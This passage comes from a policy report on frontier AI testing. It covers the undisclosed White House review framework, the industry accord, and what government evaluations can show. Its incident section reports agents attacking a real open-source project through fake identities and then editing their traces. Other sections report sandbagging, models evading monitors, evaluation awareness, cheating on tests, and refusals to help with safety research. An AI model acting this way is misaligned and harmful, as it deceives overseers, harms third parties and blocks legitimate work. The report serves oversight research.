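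In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists is more worried that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluations. These centres already do classified work and take no money from AI developers. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order has none. Testing could stay voluntary under both changes.

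### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details with developers, and the officials met the deadline. On 4 August the White House went through the resulting framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but then declined to publish it.

Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. Officials from several agencies would review each model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. They encouraged companies to send models that were nearly ready for release.

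Employees would also have limited access to a model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the developer's own employees. If she is right, the scheme would reduce the risk from models that companies use internally before release. It would also cause the more harmful kind of delay, since staff could not freely use their best model to help build the next one.

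Keeping the benchmark secret makes some sense, because a published list of hard hacking tasks would help developers train their models to pass and might help attackers too. But the order classifies only the benchmark and its threshold, not the framework, which is mostly about procedure. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". That is a weak reason to hide rules on confidentiality or on who may take part.

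The secrecy also gives large companies the advantage that Sacks fears they would get from regulation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, while companies that weren't invited had to guess whether their models qualified. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups has called for the framework to be published.

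Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the country can't govern such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Publishing the rules would help with both complaints, even though Thierer thinks the scheme gives officials too much power and McGuire thinks it gives them too little.

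The public still could not read the framework in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say whether one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted Astra and that the review was "productive", but outsiders could not verify this. The government could have fixed this while keeping testing voluntary by publishing the framework, the names of the models it had reviewed and a short account of any problems the developers had corrected.

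### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September deals with companies' internal controls. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had the idea after talking with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Zuckerberg sent round a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. Capture is clearly possible under a voluntary scheme too, since a company executive drafted the standard for his own company.

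The text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four things:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking of other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
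- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, as did Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Early reports listed Musk as signing for xAI, but the White House's December statement names SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, were at the lunch where the others agreed the text. Neither company signed, although both had joined the voluntary commitments of 2023. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two executives of the software company Palantir also attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

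Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, Mascellino reported. It contains no penalties, though it allows that its measures might eventually become law. It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed the following:

| By | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor, and announced a plan and timetable for technical controls |
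| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls into effect and, if possible, had independent board members meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The deadlines make the promises easier to check. By February, anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is and whether its board committee has met. But according to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), the companies only "will aim to" hold that meeting. They will also hire their auditors up to a month before the minimum standards are due, and they will write those standards themselves. A company could therefore meet every deadline with weak standards and an auditor who has not yet checked anything. Each company also chooses and pays its auditor, which raises the question of how independent the auditor is.

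### How voluntary the schemes are

A developer that sells to the government has more reason to take part than the order's wording suggests. Skadden lawyers expect that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning federal contracts and getting early access to government cybersecurity resources (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). This is a forecast, since the order contains no contracting rule. But a person familiar with the talks told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

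The pressure to volunteer varies greatly between companies. One that hopes for large defence contracts may feel that it has no choice, while a start-up with only private customers can ignore the invitation. A Chinese developer has no favour with the American government to lose. The scheme therefore puts the most pressure on companies that already work closely with Washington, which are probably not the ones that most need outside testing.

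Developers also know that the government can act without their consent. It used export controls to force the June suspension of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. The order did not prevent either action, because its clause on licensing states only that the order itself creates no licensing power. A critic quoted by The Next Web (2026) called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based" and close to a moratorium on new releases. Dean Ball, who wrote the administration's AI Action Plan and later joined OpenAI, thought the government's concerns were entirely legitimate but its response was excessive.

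These interventions weaken the case for leaving testing voluntary, because companies can face the delays that Sacks warns about even without a compulsory regime. A published law could at least specify which models it covers, how long a review may last and how companies can appeal. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation and told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

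## How much government tests can show

Any testing regime, voluntary or compulsory, depends on what the testers can find out. So far government testers have been good at showing that a model can do something dangerous and much worse at showing that it can't. They have also learned that a test can put people outside the laboratory at risk.

### What the institutes have found

The British and American institutes began by testing models together. They published a pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 that December, according to UK AISI. The main achievement was the practical one of getting two competing developers to let two governments examine their models before public release.

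In 2025 the testers also looked for faults in finished products. The clearest benefit came when CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent and OpenAI quickly fixed them. UK AISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic that year on the security of their models. Its red-teamers got past the safeguards of every system they tested, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak (one technique that defeats a model's safety rules across many requests) rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Outside testing probably contributed to that improvement, but developers also attack their own safeguards, so it is unclear how much of it was due to the institute.

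UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. In AISI's tests, the best models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from less than 10% two years earlier. In 2025, a model completed an expert task for the first time, one that could require ten years of human experience. Some models also beat PhD-level researchers on biology and chemistry knowledge tests, though written tests are weak evidence of what a novice could do in a laboratory.

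More detailed biology results are available for GPT-6 Astra, but they are mixed, and they come from SecureBio, a non-profit, not a government. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra scored 57.8% on a virology test, the highest score SecureBio had recorded. On a test about human pathogens it did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (65.9% against 66.5%), and on a third test it did worse (61.6% against 67.6%). SecureBio also asked a version of Astra without trained refusals to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. It reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. An official who saw only one of these four results could conclude that Astra was a big advance in biology, a small one or a step backwards.

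#### Claude Mythos Preview and later models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, called capture-the-flag, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

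The second kind uses a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out an entire attack. One range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

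Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. About a month later, the institute tested a newer version of the model, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). According to The Decoder, no model had completed Cooling Tower before. Anyone who had made plans based on the April failure would have had to reconsider them within weeks.

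These ranges are easier than real targets. They have no human defenders and few defensive tools, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks after gaining access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. According to the research group Epoch AI, some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. That is a good reason not to treat a test score as a forecast of damage, although the lack of a catastrophe soon after a launch is fairly weak evidence.

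#### What models do without being asked

UK AISI also tests for misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developer and user did not want. It considers this much harder than testing ability, because testers have to find out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity, not just whether it could. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four frontier models act as coding assistants inside an AI company, where the models had chances to sabotage safety research. The researchers found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research.

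The institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra had a more worrying result. In the pre-release tests reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often asked the user's permission for particular actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. The institute's own report, three weeks later, gave a rate of 29.2% for full supply-chain attacks. Such rates clearly depend a great deal on the scenarios, so neither 12% nor 29.2% is a fixed property of the model.

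CAISI's work on American models is harder to judge because so little of it is public. NIST says the centre's agreements with developers support "voluntary product improvements" but does not name any. It is therefore unclear how many fixes, if any, have come from the centre's more than 40 evaluations.

The table gives the known effect of each test on the model or its release.

| Model | Tester and year | Known effect |
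|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), o1 | Both institutes, 2024 | Unclear |
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI, 2025 | OpenAI fixed two flaws in the released product |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI, 2025 | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI, 2026 | Anthropic restricted access because of the model's hacking ability, but the institute's influence on that decision is unclear |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, 2026 | Unclear |
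| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI, 2026 | OpenAI released it with new monitoring, based on a system it already used internally; the institute's influence is unclear |

None of these tests is known to have changed a release date. They may still have influenced developers, who could retrain a model or tighten a filter after a bad result without announcing it. Outsiders cannot count unreported fixes, so the public case for government testing rests mostly on the testing of ChatGPT Agent and on what officials have learned about hacking.

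### Why a low score is a lower bound

A model's test score is usually a lower bound on its ability. Success on a task shows that the model can do it under the conditions of the test, but failure shows only that the testers didn't get it to succeed with the methods and time they had.

Sometimes a model fails a test because the test did not properly elicit its abilities. UK AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its own automated tests and found quality problems, including refusals and faulty use of tools. A model that refuses a hacking task, or whose tools crash halfway through, gets the same zero as a model that does not know how to hack.

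Testers may also have too little time. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. A single hard task can take up much of that time. In one of OpenAI's own tests, staff had Astra try to break into a widely used web browser, with up to 64 copies of the model working as assistants. OpenAI reports that Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that lacked some of the normal protections, and needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. A one-day test would have recorded a failure. Irregular, a private firm, used different targets and methods and saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target.

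After a model's release, businesses, hobbyists and criminals keep improving on the testers' methods. They build new tools around the model, and some of these bring out abilities that nobody had seen before. Computing also gets cheaper, so an attack that is too expensive to attempt at release may be affordable a few months later.

#### How a bigger budget raises the score

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can use on each task. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. Until late 2025 the limit mattered little, because models tended to get stuck early and more tokens only raised the cost of the test. But UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit. They solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it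 raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The institute illustrates the danger with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. It also found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. In this example the budget doubles about 4.6 times, so each doubling would add about 5.4 points.

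An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

With ten attempts, the example works out as follows:

| Tokens per attempt | One attempt succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 40% |
| 8 million | 16% | 82% |
| 32 million | 27% | 95% |
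| 50 million | 30% | 97% |

Suppose a developer's rules require extra safeguards once a model succeeds in 20% of attempts. The same model would score below that threshold with a budget of 8 million tokens and above it with 32 million. Even the 5% score would not be very reassuring if an attacker needed only one success and could try ten times.

The formula probably overstates the benefit of repetition, because a model may fail at the same point every time. Still, larger token budgets are not very expensive. AISI paid about $10 for an average run with a limit of 50 million tokens and less than $60 for the most expensive one, so ten attempts would cost an attacker around $100. Testers pay more because they have to repeat many different tasks for every model.

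The token budget has a large effect on test results. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the longest cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that the leading models could complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester with a limit of 10 million would have concluded that none of them could take over the network.

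Newer models also gain more from extra computing than older ones, so testing every model with the same token budget can understate progress between generations. With 2.5 million tokens, the length of the tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Officials who relied on the smaller budget would have underestimated both what the models could do and how quickly newer ones would surpass them.

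Testers can address this by raising the budget until the score stops rising and publishing the score at each budget. METR (2026) similarly argues that a single score is good enough when a larger budget would barely change it, but that otherwise testers need a measure that includes the budget. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the score of every model that AISI tested levelled off within the usual budget. Extra computing seems to help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it works. A low score on a medical test may therefore be much closer to a model's real limit than a low score on a hacking test.

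#### When a score is too high

Tests can also overstate the ability they are meant to measure. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability. A model that reaches the answer by an unintended route has shown some skill, but perhaps not the one the tester wanted to measure.

Models may also have seen the answers in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark built from known flaws in a web browser's software, but OpenAI suspects that prior exposure to those flaws inflated the score. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI then built a new version of the benchmark from flaws that became known after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on this version, so the improvement was real.

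Once testers have ruled out cheating and memorised answers, a cyber score is a lower bound on what a model can do in that test, but not on the damage it would do to a guarded network.

### Models that recognise a test

Testers can reduce poor elicitation by spending more time and money. A harder problem is evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested. The model may then behave differently from how it would in ordinary use, much as people drive more carefully when they see a police car.

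Models can be good at picking up clues about their surroundings. In April 2026 UK AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) meant to reveal little about where the agent was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI did this with 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, replaying each with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo Research's more artificial scenarios, Astra's rate was 41.1% when it reasoned at length and 50.6% at its maximum reasoning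 setting. GPT-5.5, the earlier model for which Apollo had comparable data, reached 27.7% when it reasoned at length.

These percentages may be too low, because they leave out cases where the model recognised the test but didn't write that down.

Evaluation awareness would matter less if it never affected behaviour, and some of OpenAI's evidence is encouraging. In the replayed tasks, an automated monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misconduct by Astra and 73 by Sol. On the tasks where neither model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. Awareness of being tested therefore does not seem to explain Astra's better conduct on those tasks, unless it recognised the test without showing it.

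Apollo drew a more cautious conclusion from its own work. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo thought that, with so much evaluation awareness and so little time for testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. That seems right, because even such a large drop could mean either that Astra is more honest or that it is better at recognising this kind of test.

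A test can also overstate how badly a model would behave in real use, because the model may behave worse when it thinks that nothing real is at stake. Astra often considered whether the institute's hacking exercises were simulated and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only after working out that the target was fake, the 12% figure would be much weaker evidence about what it would do on the real internet.

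#### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might fail a biology test that it could have passed if it expected a high score to lead to restrictions or retraining. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when staff told Astra to underperform, it could do so without being detected, even by monitors built to look for sandbagging. This shows that Astra had the ability, but is not evidence that it underperformed on its own initiative in the tests before its release. Still, testers can no longer assume that they would probably notice if a model tried. UK AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, and none is yet a standard part of a government test.

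#### From a passed test to a safe release

For these reasons, a model that passes may still be unsafe to release. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 of 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly fails 5% of the harmless ones. Two dangerous models and 76 harmless ones would pass, so a model that passes would have about a 2.6% chance of being dangerous.

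Now suppose that half the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well until it is over. All ten of these pass, along with one of the other ten, so 11 of the 87 models that pass are dangerous, or 12.6%. The test is still useful, because 20% of all the models tested are dangerous. But a pass is now much less reassuring, and the testers could not tell from the results that some models had recognised the test.

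A government can rely more on a test that finds a dangerous ability than on one that finds none. Awareness of being tested can make a model look more reckless than it is, but it cannot give the model hacking skills that it lacks.

### Removing safeguards, looking inside and monitoring use

Testers have three main ways to reduce these problems, and each helps with a different one.

Removing a model's safeguards keeps testers from mistaking a refusal to help with a dangerous experiment for an inability to help. On a set of 156 questions about laboratory experiments that had gone wrong, Astra scored 48.4%, but 63.5% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. In other biology tests, a version trained to help with everything scored about the same as the ordinary one, so refusals had hidden little of the model's ability. Government institutes already get models with reduced safeguards, which is one of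 the strongest features of their tests, but this does not stop a model from recognising a test or underperforming on purpose.

Looking inside the model could help with both. The easiest way is to read its chain of thought, which produced all the measurements of evaluation awareness above. This works only while the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour, which is becoming harder to rely on. When OpenAI asked models to change how they wrote their reasoning, without changing the task, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra also writes less reasoning and can do much more without writing any.

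OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text, so monitors can still read some of its reasoning when a task requires long thought. The company nonetheless wants auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. One candidate is to monitor activations, the numbers a model computes internally, for patterns linked with deception or with recognising a test. Such methods are immature, and outside testers could use them only if the developer gave them much deeper access than ordinary customers have.

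Monitoring after release shows what a model does for real users rather than in an artificial test. It also covers many more tasks, so it can catch rarer problems. In OpenAI's replay, serious flags occurred in about 0.063% of tasks. At that rate, a test of 500 tasks would have a 73% chance of finding none, while a million real tasks would produce about 630. OpenAI now monitors all outside use in which Astra operates tools. Its monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions in real time and can intervene when it detects severe misbehaviour.

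But monitoring begins when the model is already in use, so it may detect an attack only after the attack has started. OpenAI also found that Astra, when instructed to evade the company's internal monitors, sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent kind of alert. And because the developer runs the monitor, outsiders must again rely on the developer's own checks, which is the problem outside testing is supposed to solve. A government institute could address this by examining samples of the monitor's alerts, although it would need access to them and rules to protect users' privacy.

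### The July 2026 incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The team responsible soon found that an AI agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers a routine test in which the institute compared an old cyber range with a new one, running seven models on them 122 times in all. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

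Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It looked up the open-source project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people. Another agent left public notes offering to work with agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

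The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in a secure environment. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

#### Why it happened

The institute had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see the models' full ability. Both steps were common practice, and good elicitation calls for them. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the internet or to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need such an instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. This mistake cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes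 did the same when they had everything they needed.

Monitoring was another weakness. No system monitored the agents as they worked, and the security team caught the incident afterward through general checks on network traffic.

AISI is right to warn against concluding too much from a few runs under unusual conditions, but later experiments make it hard to dismiss the behaviour as an accident of the set-up. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

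The institute's follow-up, published on 23 October, tested whether the model had simply believed that the scenario was simulated. Researchers edited the summary of events given to Mythos 5 to make clear that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out, often after wrongly reasoning that the target was simulated.

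Recognising a simulation is a weak excuse for Astra's attacks, because a model can also persuade itself that a real person is part of a simulation, as Mythos 5 shows. A belief that "this is only a test" would therefore not reliably protect anyone. The Mythos 5 finding is about a different company's model, though, and UK AISI is still studying how such beliefs influence Astra.

#### What the institute changed

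The institute announced several changes to its tests:

- Staff now have to justify giving a model internet access, which is no longer the default on cyber ranges, and the institute is building finer controls over what an agent can reach.
- New monitoring will watch each test as it runs, and will be able to flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Staff will check that each task is correctly specified and that a model can solve it in the intended way.
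- The design of a test will assume that the model may try to exceed its instructions, and will limit in advance how far it could get.

The institute also searched for earlier incidents it might have missed. By early August it had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It planned an independent review by METR, and on 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

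These are sensible repairs, and the institute deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing failure in detail. Private testers had similar trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in a third party's test environment connected them to the internet. Testing highly capable agents carries this risk whoever does it, so a law that required more tests would also need to require safe places to run them.

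Safer tests are less realistic, however. UK AISI tested Astra in a simulation with no access to real networks, where other AI models imitated every tool and website. Astra could not hurt anyone, but it noticed some of the simulation's mistakes. Testing with an open internet connection is more convincing but also more dangerous. Testers who want to know how a model would behave in the real world now have to build simulations realistic enough to fool it, which will get harder as models improve.

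## Who pays, chooses and directs the tester

A well-designed test is of little use if the tester has a reason to soften the result. Private evaluators often have one, because the developer chooses them, decides how much they may see and in many cases pays them. Government institutes do not need the developer's money, but they answer to politicians, who may want a particular company to do well or badly.

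### Shopping for an evaluator

An evaluator that criticises a client may lose next year's contract, and many evaluators are so small that one large client matters a great deal. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that assessors may own shares in a developer, particularly if they used to work there and cannot sell yet, or may hope to work there later. They cite the warning of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. Such incentives can influence even auditors who don't lie, because they can settle each doubtful question in the client's favour and sincerely believe they are being fair.

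Evaluators who take no fee still need access to unreleased models, and developers can withdraw that access. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, is less vulnerable to this than most. One of its members wrote in the comments on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing its official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten its existence. A group whose main work is testing models before release is more vulnerable to losing access.

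The developer usually also sets the terms of the work. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, says they engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This aim is reasonable, but it leaves the company to judge which signals are meaningful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) argues that outsiders can reveal the relevant risks only if nobody restricts what they examine or how they describe their findings.

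In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees and accused them of breaking its rules on confidential information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but evaluators rely on employees to learn where the problems are, and employees who fear for their jobs will probably tell them less.

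In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the evaluator that will demand the least and give the most favorable assessment. This can work even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is dangerous and each of three evaluators independently has a 70% chance of noticing. If the developer hires all three and must publish every report, the chance that they all miss the danger is 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or 2.7%. If it may publish only the report it likes best, it needs just one evaluator to miss the danger, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 66%. The gap would be smaller in practice because real evaluators use similar methods and would tend to miss the same things, but the developer would still gain from choosing.

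### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. A private auditor visits the plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution control board.

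The rules were strict on paper. The board had to recertify audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. The low price suggests auditors often didn't take all the measurements they reported.

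The researchers worked with the board to test a different system on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
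- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

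Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants still audited under the old rules, without telling the auditors. Auditors had reported particulates, the fine particles in smoke, above the legal limit at only 7% of these plants, but the back-checks found them above it at 59%. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, where a plant would pass without its results looking suspiciously good.

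| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors placed just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that back-checks placed there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were more willing to report violations at the plants under the new rules. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the false reports, since replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones could not explain a difference within the same firms.

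#### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new rules. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The estimated difference in air pollution was only 0.05 standard deviations and could easily have been due to chance.

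Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punished violations. An honest audit gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the board was likely to act on it. The board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

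The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on honesty. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real, because the same plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

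The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers think the parts depended on one another. With back-checks but no random assignment, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win clients. With higher pay but no back-checks, auditors could take the extra money and keep inventing readings. The pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when their pay began to depend on accuracy, which is some separate evidence for that rule.

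### How far the result carries over to AI

Auditors in Gujarat's old system could lose their certificates, which is also the main safeguard in the congressional plans for licensed AI auditors. The safeguard failed in Gujarat because the board rarely had independent readings that could expose a false report. A licensing office for AI auditors could have the same problem unless somebody repeats part of the auditors' work.

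Repeating the work is much harder in AI. Two teams can check a chimney's emissions against a legal limit using the same equipment, but AI evaluators have no comparable instrument. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to get results that mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told the programme that each step from testing a model to testing a larger system or several interacting agents adds sources of variation.

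Chance variation alone can hide a lenient evaluator. Suppose a model can complete a hacking task in 20% of attempts, and two honest teams each run it 50 times. Their results will typically differ by several percentage points, and a ten-point gap would not be unusual, so a back-check of that size could not expose an evaluator who reported 10% instead of 20%. With 1,000 runs each, a ten-point gap would be very hard to explain by chance, but it still would not prove dishonesty, since one team might have used better prompts or a larger token budget.

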